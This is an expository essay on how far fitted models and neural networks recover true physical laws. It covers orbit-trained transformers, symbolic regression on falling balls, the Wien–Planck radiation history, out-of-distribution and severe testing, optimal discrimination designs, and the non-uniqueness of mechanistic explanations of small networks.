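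Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that Vafa's transformer failed because of how it received its data. The 7,000 bins start out as unrelated symbols, so the network has to learn which bins are next to each other. In the trained network, the best linear readout of a bin's position from its internal code had an R² of only 0.86. Circular orbits became four blurred clusters, which makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force.

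The bins also hide much of gravity's effect. Half the training sequences had time steps of one week. In a week, the sun's gravity pulls the Earth off a straight path by about 0.007 times the Earth–sun distance, or about half the width of a bin. For a planet ten times as far out, the shift is about a two-hundredth of a bin. When shifts are this small, a long record of past positions is much more useful than the last few.

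Liu and colleagues made three changes:

- They gave the transformer continuous coordinates instead of bins.
- They added noise to the past positions during training, so that small errors no longer built up and threw the predicted planet off its orbit.
- They varied the number of past positions that the network could use.

They then used a linear probe to look for physical quantities inside the network. The probe fits each quantity as a weighted sum of the network's internal values. The table lists the R² of these fits for the force and for the shape and orientation of the ellipse.

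| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network given two positions represents the force almost perfectly, and the one given 100 positions represents the ellipse. The longer history also improves predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out errors. Choosing the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore select Kepler's description over Newton's.

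With only two positions, accurate prediction nearly guarantees that one can find the force. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt².

The network receives two positions, so to predict the next one it has to compute the acceleration in some form. Two positions are enough because every star in the data of Liu and colleagues has the same mass. In Vafa's data the masses varied tenfold, and two positions contain too little information to determine a star's mass, so a transformer limited to them couldn't have predicted those orbits accurately.

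Liu and colleagues suggest that the force-based network would perform better in situations unlike its training data, but describe this as speculation. They also note that a linear probe finds only quantities that the researcher thought to look for.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the test is flawed because the original transformer contains approximate information about the force and fine-tuning destroys it. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of getting the force from the network. The 50 test sets were simulations with parameters, such as the star's mass, outside the training distribution.

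| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear fit to the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

Fine-tuning mostly altered the deeper layers and weakened their representation of speed and distance. The same study shows that fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. On simulations of a supernova, where the networks predicted the motion of the gas badly, a linear probe for the energy had an error of 140%. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the error to 18%, evidently because the network learned the new task from the examples.

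This is a good reason to distrust fine-tuning as a measure of what a network had already learned. But it doesn't show that Vafa's transformer had learned Newton's law. An average error of 25% is large, and a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83. When Internò and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the probe's output, they obtained 1/r² plus a remainder that depends on r and m₂. Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by the star's mass, but the 1/r² term in their formula is the same for every star.

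Internò and colleagues attribute part of the damage to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the sun's mass. This fits one of Vafa's tests, which used only our solar system. But in the test that led to the five formulas, the stars had between 0.5 and 5 times the sun's mass, so a lack of variety in mass can't explain that failure.

The two replies agree more than their titles suggest. Both find approximate information about the force in networks that use a long history, and Liu and colleagues find precise information only after restricting the history. A probe alone can't show whether a network uses this information to make its predictions.

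An earlier study, *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), recovered Newton's law of gravitation by building in more physics. It trained a graph neural network, which represents bodies and the connections between them, on 30 years of trajectories of the sun, planets and large moons. Symbolic regression then turned the force the network had learned into a formula equivalent to Newton's. The method assumed that the law is the same in every place and direction, that force equals mass times acceleration, and that two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other. These assumptions rule out a network that only continues ellipses, but they don't specify how the force changes with distance, so the network had to learn the inverse-square relationship from the data.

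## Laws inferred from real measurements in one regime

Most of the tests so far used simulated data, so the researchers knew the law that generated the data. Judging a formula fitted to real measurements requires a case where other evidence has already established a better law, such as the fall of a ball through air or the radiation from a hot body.

### Balls dropped from a bridge

De Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of Physics From Data*, tested SINDy on height measurements from videos of balls dropped from a bridge in Vancouver, about 35 metres above the landing site. Each ball was dropped twice and filmed with a hand-held iPad at 15 frames a second. The researchers excluded a bowling ball because its recording was faulty, which left ten balls, including four whiffle balls (light plastic balls with holes). A typical fall gave 49 height measurements in just over three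 seconds. No ball clearly reached its terminal velocity, the steady speed at which air resistance balances gravity.

How air resistance grows with speed depends on the Reynolds number, which is proportional to speed times diameter. At low Reynolds numbers, drag is proportional to the speed v. At higher ones it is roughly proportional to v², until it drops suddenly at the drag crisis. The paper's formula gives the balls maximum Reynolds numbers between 78,000 and 395,000, though its table lists values 2.25 times as large. Most of the measurements should therefore show roughly quadratic drag. With upward as positive, a falling ball should obey v′ = −9.8 + cv², where c depends on the ball.

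The library contained all products of the height x and the velocity v up to degree three. When SINDy fitted each ball separately, most of the equations included a spurious height term. Two others had only a constant acceleration and no air resistance. The appendices of the preprint, *Discovery of Physics from Data* (2019), give this equation for one fall of the tennis ball, with a threshold of 0.1:

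v′ = −14.865 + 0.108x − 0.291v.

According to this equation, a tennis ball released from rest at 137 metres would hang in the air, and one released higher would rise. The equation can include height because height and speed are related within a single fall, just as the pendulum's angle and speed are related within a single swing. Without drag, a ball dropped from height h has speed v at height x given by v² = 2g(h − x), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so a height term and a constant can together replace a v² term.

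de Silva and colleagues then required all ten equations to contain the same terms, with different coefficients. Their program added up the absolute values of each term's coefficients over the ten balls and deleted the term if the total was below 1.5. This removed the height terms and left a constant and a linear drag term for every ball. The table shows the accelerations for four of them.

| Ball | First drop | Second drop |
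|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | −9.34 + 0.05v | −9.44 − 0.03v |
| Tennis ball | −9.08 − 0.13v | −8.64 − 0.12v |
| Blue basketball | −6.71 + 0.15v | −7.50 + 0.07v |
| Whiffle ball 2 | −9.81 − 0.56v | −9.79 − 0.48v |

A falling ball has negative v, so linear drag needs a negative coefficient. Seven of the 20 equations have a positive coefficient, so in them the air speeds the ball up. Under its first equation, the blue basketball would break the sound barrier after about 14 seconds. De Silva and colleagues explain that these balls fell with almost constant acceleration and that the remaining effect of drag was not much larger than the measurement error. The constants also vary so much that someone using only these data would infer a different strength of gravity for each ball.

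### Why SINDy preferred linear drag

The researchers attribute the missing v² term partly to noise and partly to the drag coefficient falling as speed rises. But the program's deletion rule would have removed the term even with perfect estimates. The researchers estimate that c is below 0.08 for every ball, so the ten coefficients add up to less than 0.8, well under the limit of 1.5.

The standard drag formula gives the tennis ball a small c, about 0.017, but at 20 metres per second the drag term still reduces the ball's acceleration by 6.8 metres per second squared, more than two thirds of the acceleration due to gravity.

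Simulated falls support this explanation. When the true drag was linear, the shared-terms method found the right equation even with up to half a metre of noise, far more than the 0.035 to 0.065 metres estimated for the videos. When de Silva and colleagues added a v² term with a coefficient of about 0.1, the learned equations hardly changed and never included that term, even without noise.

One simulation in the preprint used realistic drag, no noise and a much lower threshold, 0.004. SINDy returned

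v′ = −9.810 − 0.005v + 0.17v².

The v² term should be positive, because drag pushes a falling ball upward, although the preprint calls that sign unphysical. The printed coefficient, 0.17, is probably a misprint for 0.017. With 0.17 the ball could never exceed 7.6 metres per second, but the constant acceleration that SINDy fitted to the same fall, −6.345, implies a final speed of about 21. If it is a misprint, SINDy came close to the right law once the threshold allowed a v² term.

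Lowering the threshold did not recover the quadratic law for the real tennis ball. At 0.002, the equation had seven terms and a constant of +45.5, which on its own would push the ball upward. Both noise and the threshold therefore prevented the law's recovery.

### Forecasts for the same balls

de Silva and colleagues also fitted four kinds of equation to each fall and used them to predict the ball's height after 2.8 seconds in its other fall. Adding linear drag to constant acceleration reduced the error considerably. Adding quadratic drag as well made little difference, and longer equations did slightly worse.

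They then extended the predictions to 15 seconds. For the golf ball, the longest equation's prediction diverged to minus infinity after about seven seconds. For one whiffle ball, the equations with and without a v² term agreed closely because the fitted v² coefficient was almost zero. No ball had fallen for 15 seconds, so these forecasts could show where the equations disagreed but not which was right.

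*Symbolic Physics Learner* (2022), which introduces a formula-search program, tests extrapolation on the same recordings, including the bowling ball. It fits formulas to the first two seconds of each fall and tests them on the rest. The table gives the root-mean-square errors in metres.

| Ball | Program's own formula | Cubic in time | Quadratic drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 0.09 | 0.46 | 1.30 |
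| Tennis ball | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Whiffle ball 1 | 1.26 | 1.27 | 0.46 |
| Yellow whiffle ball | 0.65 | 4.16 | 1.60 |

The cubic beat the quadratic-drag formula on 8 of the 11 balls, although no cubic in time can level off at a terminal velocity. One likely reason is that the drag formula, c₀ + c₁ ln cosh(c₂t), assumes the ball is at rest at time zero, while the cubic allows any starting velocity. At 25 metres per second, a timing error of one video frame produces a position error of 1.7 metres, which is as large as most of the drag formula's errors.

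A formula for linear drag did far worse, with typical errors of 6 to 10 metres. The form of the law can't explain these errors, because with suitable constants the formula can match the parabola of a ball without drag as closely as desired. The fitting program probably stopped at poor constants. Extrapolation errors in this test depend on the starting conditions and the fitting procedure as well as the law.

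A longer fall would easily distinguish the two drag laws. Suppose one tennis ball has linear drag with the average coefficient that SINDy found, 0.125, and another has quadratic drag with c = 0.017, both under ordinary gravity. Dropped from 35 metres, the first lands after 2.83 seconds and the second after 2.94, less than two video frames apart. From 200 metres, they land after about 7.4 and 10.0 seconds.

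### Wien's law of radiation

In the second case, physicists did extend the measurements. A black body absorbs all the radiation that falls on it, and when heated it emits a spectrum that depends only on its temperature. Physicists approximate one with a hot cavity that has a small opening. Wilhelm Wien published a formula for this spectrum in 1896, and Max Planck published a better one in 1900:

- Wien: E = Cλ⁻⁵e^(−x)
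- Planck: E = Cλ⁻⁵/(e^x − 1)

Here E is the intensity at wavelength λ, and x = c/(λT), where T is the absolute temperature and c is now a constant, about 14,400 when λ is in micrometres. In modern notation x = hν/kT, where ν is the frequency, h is Planck's constant and k is Boltzmann's constant.

Wien's formula for thermal radiation gives Planck's intensity multiplied by 1 − e^(−x), where x = hc/λkT, so it is 0.1% too low at x = 7 and 37% too low at x = 1. For a body at 1,500 kelvin, the error grows from 0.03% at a wavelength of 1.2 micrometres to 15% at 5 micrometres and 83% at 51 micrometres.

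Dieter Hoffmann recounts the measurements in an essay in Büttner, Darrigol and colleagues (2000), *Revisiting the Quantum Discontinuity*. In February 1899, Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim, of Germany's national measurement institute in Berlin, reported measurements at wavelengths up to 6 micrometres that showed hints of a departure from Wien's law. By November they called the discrepancies systematic. But Friedrich Paschen, in Hannover, had made similar measurements that agreed with Wien's law, so the question stayed open. *Kritisches zur schwarzen Strahlung* notes that Paschen later published new data that also deviated strongly from the law.

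One sign of trouble with Wien's formula was that its constant, c, had to change with wavelength to fit the measurements. *On the Heat Radiation of Long Wave Length Emitted by Black Bodies* (Rubens and Kurlbaum, 1901) lists the values Lummer and Pringsheim needed, which rise from 13,900 at 1.2 micrometres to 16,400 at 5. If Planck's formula is right, fitting Wien's formula over a narrow range of temperatures gives an apparent constant of c/(1 − e^(−x)), where x = c/(λT). This rises with wavelength and is about 16,900 at 5 micrometres and 1,500 kelvin.

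A narrow temperature range could also hide the problem. In 1898 Hermann Beckmann measured radiation at 24 and 32 micrometres from bodies between about −80 °C and 600 °C. One of Wien's curves fitted the data, but only with c = 26,000 instead of 14,500. Rubens and Kurlbaum attributed the good fit to the limited temperature range. According to the encyclopedia entry *Rubens, Heinrich (Henri Leopold)*, Rubens had first tried to explain the strange constant as measurement error.

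Wien's law also had theoretical support. In 1899 Planck derived it from an assumption about the entropy of the oscillators that emit and absorb the radiation, and he believed that no other assumption was possible. After the first reports of deviations from the law, he strengthened the derivation in March 1900 with a plausible hypothesis that later proved false, according to *I didn't reflect much on what I was doing*, a history of the formula. He then realised that infinitely many entropy functions, each with its own radiation law, satisfied the same theoretical requirements.

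### Measurements at longer wavelengths

Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum reached values of λT (wavelength times temperature) three times as large as earlier spectroscopic measurements had. They reflected the radiation repeatedly from fluorite or rock salt. Each mineral reflects strongly only in narrow bands of the far infrared, so after four to six reflections little radiation outside those bands remained. They used black bodies at temperatures from −188 °C, reached with liquid air, to about 1,500 °C.

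The table gives Rubens and Kurlbaum's results for rock salt at 51.2 micrometres, in millimetres on the galvanometer scale. The signal is zero at 20 °C, the temperature of the apparatus, and they scaled each formula to match the measurement at 1,000 °C.

| Temperature (°C) | Measured | Wien | Rayleigh | Lummer–Jahnke | Planck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −188 | −20.6 | −107.5 | −19 | −24.5 | −21.9 |
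| 250 | 31.0 | 63.5 | 28.5 | 31 | 30.4 |
| 500 | 64.5 | 96 | 62.5 | 65.5 | 63.8 |
| 1,500 | 196.8 | 147.5 | 202 | 198 | 200 |

With this scaling, Wien's formula reaches 194 millimetres only at an infinite temperature. Rubens and Kurlbaum measured that value at 1,474 °C. Stray radiation made up almost 8% of the signal at that temperature, but they measured it separately and corrected for it. Even uncorrected, an error of that size could not have produced the gap between the formula and the measurement.

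On 7 October 1900, Rubens told Planck that at the longest wavelengths the intensity followed a law proposed by Lord Rayleigh, in which it is proportional to temperature. Planck now had one law for each end of the spectrum. For an oscillator with energy U and entropy S, Wien's law makes d²S/dU² proportional to −1/U, and Rayleigh's makes it proportional to −1/U². Planck joined them with an expression that in modern notation is

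d²S/dU² = −k/(U(hν + U)).

When U is much smaller than hν, this approaches Wien's case, and when U is much larger, it approaches Rayleigh's. Planck's formula, which he presented on 19 October, follows from it. In *On an improvement of Wien's equation for the spectrum*, Planck (1900) described Wien's law as at most a limiting case, whose simple form was "due only to a restriction to short wave lengths and low temperatures".

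Otto Lummer and Eugen Jahnke had proposed a formula with two adjustable exponents that fitted the new data almost as well as Planck's. Rubens and Kurlbaum preferred Planck's because it was simpler. Choosing the simpler formula gave the right answer here, but it would have given the wrong one earlier, when simplicity favoured Wien's. The Planck and Lummer–Jahnke formulas differ most at short wavelengths. If they are matched at their peaks, the Lummer–Jahnke formula gives less than a thirtieth of Planck's intensity for yellow light from a body at 1,000 kelvin. Planck's formula also agreed with later measurements at even longer wavelengths, according to *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026), a review.

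### Why only one of the ties broke

Rubens and Kurlbaum could vary wavelength and temperature separately, so they could reach conditions where Wien's formula was wrong by far more than their measurement error. In the bridge experiment, gravity and the height of the bridge determined the balls' speeds. de Silva and colleagues suggest dropping balls from greater heights, or through a denser fluid, to make the quadratic term easier to detect. Until someone does so, the recordings support linear drag about as well as quadratic drag, and the reason to prefer the quadratic law comes from earlier experiments on fluids.

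Both cases involve errors that simulated data often lack. Wind, spin and the ball's unsteady wake can change a fall, and none of them was in SINDy's library. A wrong release time shifts every later height in the same recording, so it doesn't average out as independent noise does. The stray radiation in Berlin grew with temperature, as did the gap between the formulas. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023) includes Planck's law in a benchmark of nine historical discoveries. The benchmark uses the original data where they are easily available and otherwise generates data from the known formula and adds noise. The generated data don't include conflicting measurements from another laboratory, such as Paschen's, or a signal contaminated by another source.

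These two cases can't show how often a law fitted in one regime fails in another. Wien's law is famous partly because it failed, and the falling balls are a useful test because physicists already knew about drag. Estimating that rate would require a set of laws chosen before anyone had measured outside the range they were fitted to.

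## What an out-of-distribution test can and cannot establish

Suppose the student's program has returned the Taylor cubic from data between −1 and 1. The student then measures the output at x = 3 and gets 0.2, but the cubic predicts −1.5. Noise of 0.1 is too small to explain the difference, so the cubic can't be right at x = 3. It is still just as accurate between −1 and 1, as Wien's formula still is at short wavelengths.

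A prediction can fail for reasons other than a wrong formula, such as the timing errors in the falling-ball videos or a change in the process between the two ranges. A failure also doesn't show whether the formula has the wrong form or only a wrong constant.

Passing an out-of-distribution test establishes less than failing one, because a pass eliminates only the rival models whose predictions at the tested inputs differ from the measurements by more than the noise. The table gives the errors of the Taylor polynomials for sine.

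| Degree | Error at x = 1 | Error at x = 3 | Error at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.008 | 1.64 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.38 | 35.1 |
| 7 | 0.000003 | 0.05 | 20.5 |
| 9 | 0.00000002 | 0.004 | 7.3 |

A measurement at x = 3 rules out the polynomials of degree three and five, but those of degree seven and nine pass. The student now knows the function's value at 3 but not at 6. A measurement at 6 rules out all four, but the degree-15 polynomial passes with an error of 0.04. At x = 12, its error is about 4,300. Each test extends the range where the student knows the function, but some polynomial always fits the extended range and fails beyond it.

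### A polynomial that passed

El Hasadi and Padding (2020), in *On the Existence of Logarithmic Terms in the Drag Coefficient*, ran almost exactly this test. They gave a symbolic-regression program 5,000 values of sin x between 0 and π/2, where the sine only rises, to see whether it could predict the fall that follows. From the formulas it returned, they chose

0.9999x − 0.1665x³ + 0.00826x⁵ − 0.000173x⁷.

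This formula reproduces the sine's peak and trough between −π and π, and the paper concludes that symbolic regression can generalise beyond its training data. The sine and the polynomial both change sign with x, so the errors at negative x repeat those at positive x, and half of the test adds no information. The polynomial does extrapolate well from π/2 to π, but it becomes inaccurate just outside the tested range.

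| x | sin x | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| π/2 | 1 | 1.000 |
| π | 0 | −0.016 |
| 3π/2 | −1 | −2.44 |
| 2π | 0 | −21.0 |

El Hasadi and Padding also trained a ReLU network, which gave a constant 1 at every tested input above π/2. The polynomial fits the sine much better than the network does between −π and π. But if the network's output stays at 1, the network is closer to the sine from about x = 4.9 onwards, so the ranking of the two models depends on where the test stops.

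El Hasadi and Padding apply the same reasoning to the drag on a sphere. The drag coefficient is the drag force divided by a standard force that depends on the fluid's density, the flow speed and the sphere's size. They fitted two formulas for the coefficient to data at Reynolds numbers up to 190,000, one made of powers of the Reynolds number and one mostly of powers of its logarithm. Both formulas fall at higher Reynolds numbers, roughly where experiments show the drag crisis. They take this as evidence that the logarithmic formula approximates the underlying physical law.

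The 8,500 training values came from an earlier empirical formula, not from measurements. That formula stays nearly constant above a Reynolds number of 10,000 and has no drag crisis. A program that recovered it exactly would have failed this test, and the two new formulas passed only because they departed from it.

The paper also fits a logarithmic formula to about 450 real measurements. With its printed coefficients, this formula has no drag crisis either. It gives a drag coefficient of about 1 at a Reynolds number of one million, where the first logarithmic formula gives 0.3. At ten million, the first formula gives about −0.5, which would mean that the flow pushes the sphere upstream.

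El Hasadi and Padding consider whether the agreement with the drag crisis could be luck. They reject this partly because their method had also predicted the sine's unexpected turns. Since the sine formula fails by 2π, that success only weakly supports the drag formulas.

### A sine that fails

A formula of the right form can also do badly beyond the training range. Suppose the student fits a sine wave and gets sin(1.01x) instead of sin x. Between −1 and 1, the two differ by at most 0.006, which is less than the gap between the sine and the Taylor cubic. A 1% error in the frequency is also easy to make. With noise of 0.1, it is the typical error after about 570 evenly spread measurements if the student knows the wave's height, or about 40,000 if the student must estimate the height too.

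At x, the fitted wave is ahead of the true one by 0.01x radians. Over one full wave near x, the mean squared error is about 1 − cos(0.01x), and the variance of the sine is ½, so

R² ≈ 2 cos(0.01x) − 1.

| Test centred near x | R² of sin(1.01x) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.76 |
| 105 | 0 |
| 314 | −3 |
| 628 | 1 |

Near x = 314, one wave peaks where the other has a trough. Predicting zero everywhere would give a smaller error there than this formula, even though only one of the formula's digits is wrong. Near x = 628, the formula fits almost perfectly again.

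These examples count against the idea in *Complex Equation Learner* that low extrapolation error is a practical proxy for having found the true formula. The polynomial passes the test between π/2 and π despite having the wrong form, and sin(1.01x) fails near x = 314 even though its form is correct. The proxy is more reasonable for the paper's own benchmarks, which have short, known formulas, because a flexible approximation usually fails somewhere outside the training range. But a score from one test range is weak evidence about the form unless we also know how wide the range was and how accurately the program could estimate the constants.

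Refitting helps tell a wrong constant from a wrong form. If the student adds measurements near 314 and tries a range of frequencies, a frequency of 1 fits all the data, but no choice of coefficients would make the cubic fit. The cubic's coefficients also change with the fitting range. The best least-squares fit to the sine is 0.998x − 0.158x³ between −1 and 1, but 0.88x − 0.099x³ between −3 and 3.

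*Integrating prior knowledge in equation discovery* uses such changes as a reason to reject a model. If the recovered functions, such as a friction curve, vary greatly between experiments with different starting conditions or driving forces, the assumed equation is wrong. The constant in Wien's formula had to rise with wavelength, which was a similar warning about that formula.

### Choosing a model by its test score

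A test becomes part of the training data once the student uses it to choose between formulas. Suppose the student has the four Taylor polynomials and keeps the one closest to an accurate measurement at x = 3, which is the polynomial of degree nine. The student chose it for its small error at 3, so that error isn't independent evidence that it extrapolates. At x = 6 it is off by 7.3. The same problem arises when someone picks a formula from a Pareto front by its score outside the training range.

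A wrong formula can also pass an out-of-distribution test by luck. If each of 20 wrong formulas has an independent 5% chance of passing a noisy test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Assessing the chosen formula therefore requires fresh data, preferably from a range not used for training or the first test.

Philosophers have long argued about whether evidence counts for less when someone used it to build the hypothesis. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, gives two examples from the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. Within a day, people made nineteen telephone calls claiming responsibility, all after the first news reports. The calls were poor evidence, since anyone who had heard the news could have made one. Investigators also found an identification number on a piece of the van that had carried the bomb, and used it to trace the man who had rented the van. The number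 was good evidence, even though they had used it to arrive at their suspect.

On this view, the value of a good fit depends on how easily the same procedure could have produced one for a false hypothesis. Choosing among polynomials of ever higher degree will produce a good fit at x = 3 whatever the true function is. But if the true function were a polynomial, adjusting the frequency of a single sine wave would very probably fail to fit a hundred accurate measurements between −10 and 10. If the wave does fit, the student could therefore reasonably trust it on that range, even after using all the data to fit it.

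### Where to measure next

The best place for a test is where the remaining models' predictions differ most. For sin x and its Taylor cubic with fixed coefficients, that means measuring as far from zero as the instrument allows. The choice is harder when the student can refit the cubic after each measurement, because refitting can bring the curve closer to the new data.

Atkinson and Fedorov proposed a criterion for this case in 1975, now called T-optimality. They treat one model, η, as true, and let the rival η₂ have adjustable parameters θ. A design is a list of inputs xᵢ with the share wᵢ of the measurements to take at each. Its value is

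Δ = min over θ of Σ wᵢ (η(xᵢ) − η₂(xᵢ, θ))²,

which is the mean squared gap that remains after the rival has adapted as well as it can. The T-optimal design is the one with the largest Δ.

A design can be scored by the average squared gap that remains between a model and its rival after the rival is refitted to make that average as small as possible. Dette and Titoff prove that the highest achievable score is E², where E is the smallest maximum gap that any version of the rival can achieve over the allowed range. No design can score higher, because the rival can always be fitted to the version whose gap never exceeds E, which keeps the average squared gap at or below E². The best design measures only where that version's gap is largest, in proportions such that refitting the rival can't reduce the average.

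For the sine between −3 and 3, the cubic with the smallest maximum gap is about 0.849x − 0.092x³, and E is 0.086. The gap reaches this size at six inputs:

| Inputs | Share of the measurements at each |
|---|---|
| −0.89 and 0.89 | 21% |
| −2.39 and 2.39 | 20% |
| −3 and 3 | 9% |

With noise of 0.1 and the earlier threshold of three standard errors, the student needs about 12 measurements in these proportions to rule out every cubic, or about 30 if they are spread evenly.

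Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2012), in *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models*, simulated a simpler case, distinguishing a cubic from a straight line with 48 noisy measurements at inputs between −1 and 1. The usual design takes twelve measurements at each of four equally spaced inputs. The T-optimal design takes eight at each end of the range and sixteen at each of −½ and ½. When the cubic term was 2x³ and the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the test detected the curve in 90% of simulations with the T-optimal design and 64% with the usual one.

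Atkinson and Fedorov's criterion requires choosing which model to treat as true. *Optimal discriminating designs for several competing regression models* (2013) constructs designs for a set of models without singling one out. Experimenters can also choose measurements one at a time. *Robust Discrimination Designs* describes Hunter and Reiner's 1965 rule, under which experimenters fit both models to the data so far and take the next measurement where the fitted curves differ most. The active-learning version of SINDy applies the same idea to an ensemble of equations.

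All these methods compare only the models on a list. The six inputs above are a good choice for distinguishing the sine from cubics, but they cannot distinguish it from a function that equals the sine at those inputs and differs between them. Dette and Titoff point out that T-optimal designs often use too few inputs to estimate every coefficient of the larger model. One of the best designs for telling a line from a cubic uses three inputs, and infinitely many cubics pass through any three points. It therefore makes sense to take some measurements at other inputs, where no listed rival predicts anything unusual.

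### Severe tests

Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, gives a general account of when a pass counts as evidence. Data support a hypothesis H only to the extent that two conditions hold:

- H agrees with the data;
- H would probably not have agreed so well if it were false.

Mayo calls a test severe if it meets the second condition. Suppose the student will accept sin x if the measurement at x = 3 is within two standard errors of 0.141, the value of sin x there. The table shows how often sin x would pass if a different function were true.

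| True function | Chance that sin x passes, 1 measurement | Chance that sin x passes, average of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| sin x | 95% | 95% |
| Taylor cubic | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Taylor polynomial of degree 5 | 3% | practically 0 |
| Taylor polynomial of degree 7 | 93% | 0.1% |
| sin(1.01x) | 94% | 16% |
| Taylor polynomial of degree 9 | 95% | 94% |

A single measurement is a severe test of the claim that the function is not the cubic, but it does little to test whether the function is a sine. Taking a hundred measurements makes the test more severe against some rivals, but hardly more severe against the degree-nine polynomial.

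The severity of a test depends on how well it can distinguish between models, not on whether its data are new. A measurement at x = 1.05 is outside the training range, but the sine and the cubic differ there by only 0.01, a tenth of the noise, so one measurement there would hardly distinguish them. Conversely, physicists already knew about the unexplained part of Mercury's orbit when Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for it, and they still treated the match as strong evidence for the theory.

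Mayo warns against accepting a hypothesis because it does much better than one alternative. A single white swan rules out "all swans are black", so it favours "90% of swans are white" over that hypothesis as strongly as possible, but it leaves almost every other percentage open. Papers on symbolic regression run the same risk when they test a new formula only against a neural network that levels off.

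Many Bayesian statisticians reject the second condition. According to the likelihood principle, the evidence in a data set depends only on how probable each hypothesis makes the observed data, so it doesn't matter whether the student proposed the degree-nine polynomial before or after measuring at x = 3. Mayo replies that one can always construct a hypothesis that fits perfectly after seeing the data, so a method that ignores how people found their hypotheses will often indicate strong evidence for false ones. This objection is strongest against tests that compare two hypotheses by their fit alone. A Bayesian who also assigns initial probabilities can give a low one to a formula tailored to the data.

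*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* raises the technical objection that severity does not converge as the sample grows unless the threshold for a severe pass depends on the sample size. This matters for a rule that accepts or rejects hypotheses in the long run, but it does not affect the calculation in the table, which only identifies the rivals a given test would have caught.

### When every output agrees

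Even a severe test of the function may reveal little about the mechanism. *Integrating prior knowledge in equation discovery* considers oscillators of the form

x″ + f₁(x′) + f₂(x) = F(t),

where f₁ describes friction, f₂ a spring and F an outside force. Adding 5 to f₁ and subtracting 5 from f₂ changes neither the equation nor any motion it predicts, but it changes what one would say about the friction and the spring. Recordings of the motion can't settle the matter, inside or outside the training range. One has to add a fact, for instance that friction is zero when nothing moves.

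The same can happen with a network. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and return the remainder after division by 59. There are only 3,481 possible input pairs, so a test can cover them all. The networks still learned different methods.

Both methods place the numbers around a circle, like the 12 hours on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1.

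- The *clock* method adds angles. Ten is at 300° and three at 90°, which makes 390°, or 30°, the position of 1.
- The *pizza* method takes the midpoint of the two positions. For 10 and 3, it lies on a line through the centre at 15°. The midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 1 lie on the same line, so the line gives the answer.

The pizza method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8 but a different sum, so the midpoint doesn't determine the sum. The networks avoid this problem by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

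A network gives every possible answer c a score and returns the answer with the highest one. For inputs a and b on one circle, the scores are

- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. The extra factor in the pizza score doesn't depend on c, so it changes the size of the scores without changing which is highest. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell the methods apart, but someone who also sees the scores can. What counts as observationally equivalent therefore depends on which outputs one records.

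Zhong and colleagues compared two networks, one with the usual attention mechanism, which lets a transformer multiply its inputs, and one without it.

| Measurement | Without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the score's response to small changes in each input's code | 99% | 33% |
| Share of the score's variation unrelated to a − b (0 to 1) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91% | 100% |

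All three rows suggest that the network without attention uses the pizza method and the other uses the clock method. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the first network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75%.

The surgery also shows why a network's method can matter to someone who cares only about its answers. With one circle left, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain values of a − b, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. An engineer who wants to shrink or modify a network needs to know which method it uses, just as Koopmans's economist needs to know the right structure before a new tax takes effect.

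These may not be two different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined one of the pizza networks and argues that it follows the same abstract procedure as the clock networks. Each group of units responds to numbers at a regular spacing, for example about every fourth number. One group alone leaves many possible answers, but groups with different spacings together single out one, much as the Chinese remainder theorem identifies a number from its remainders. The two papers can both be right, because the networks share a method at this level of description but carry it out with different operations. Those operations determine what happens when someone removes a circle.

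### Whether the inside settles it

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the algorithm inside a trained network, mostly by intervening on it. They remove parts of the network and check whether the rest still works. They also replace an internal value with the one the network computed for a different input, and check whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. These interventions can show that a network uses a piece of information, which the linear probes on the orbit-trained transformer could not.

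In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether this evidence leads to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible part of it.

They found 85 subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each one, they found an average of 536 ways to label its units with logic gates that matched the units' behaviour. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that might carry them out. Both algorithms passed the replacement test perfectly, in 159 placements altogether.

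The number of explanations grew with the size of the network, and no network had exactly one. The median was 38 labelled subnetworks when each hidden layer had two units and 910,000 when each had five.

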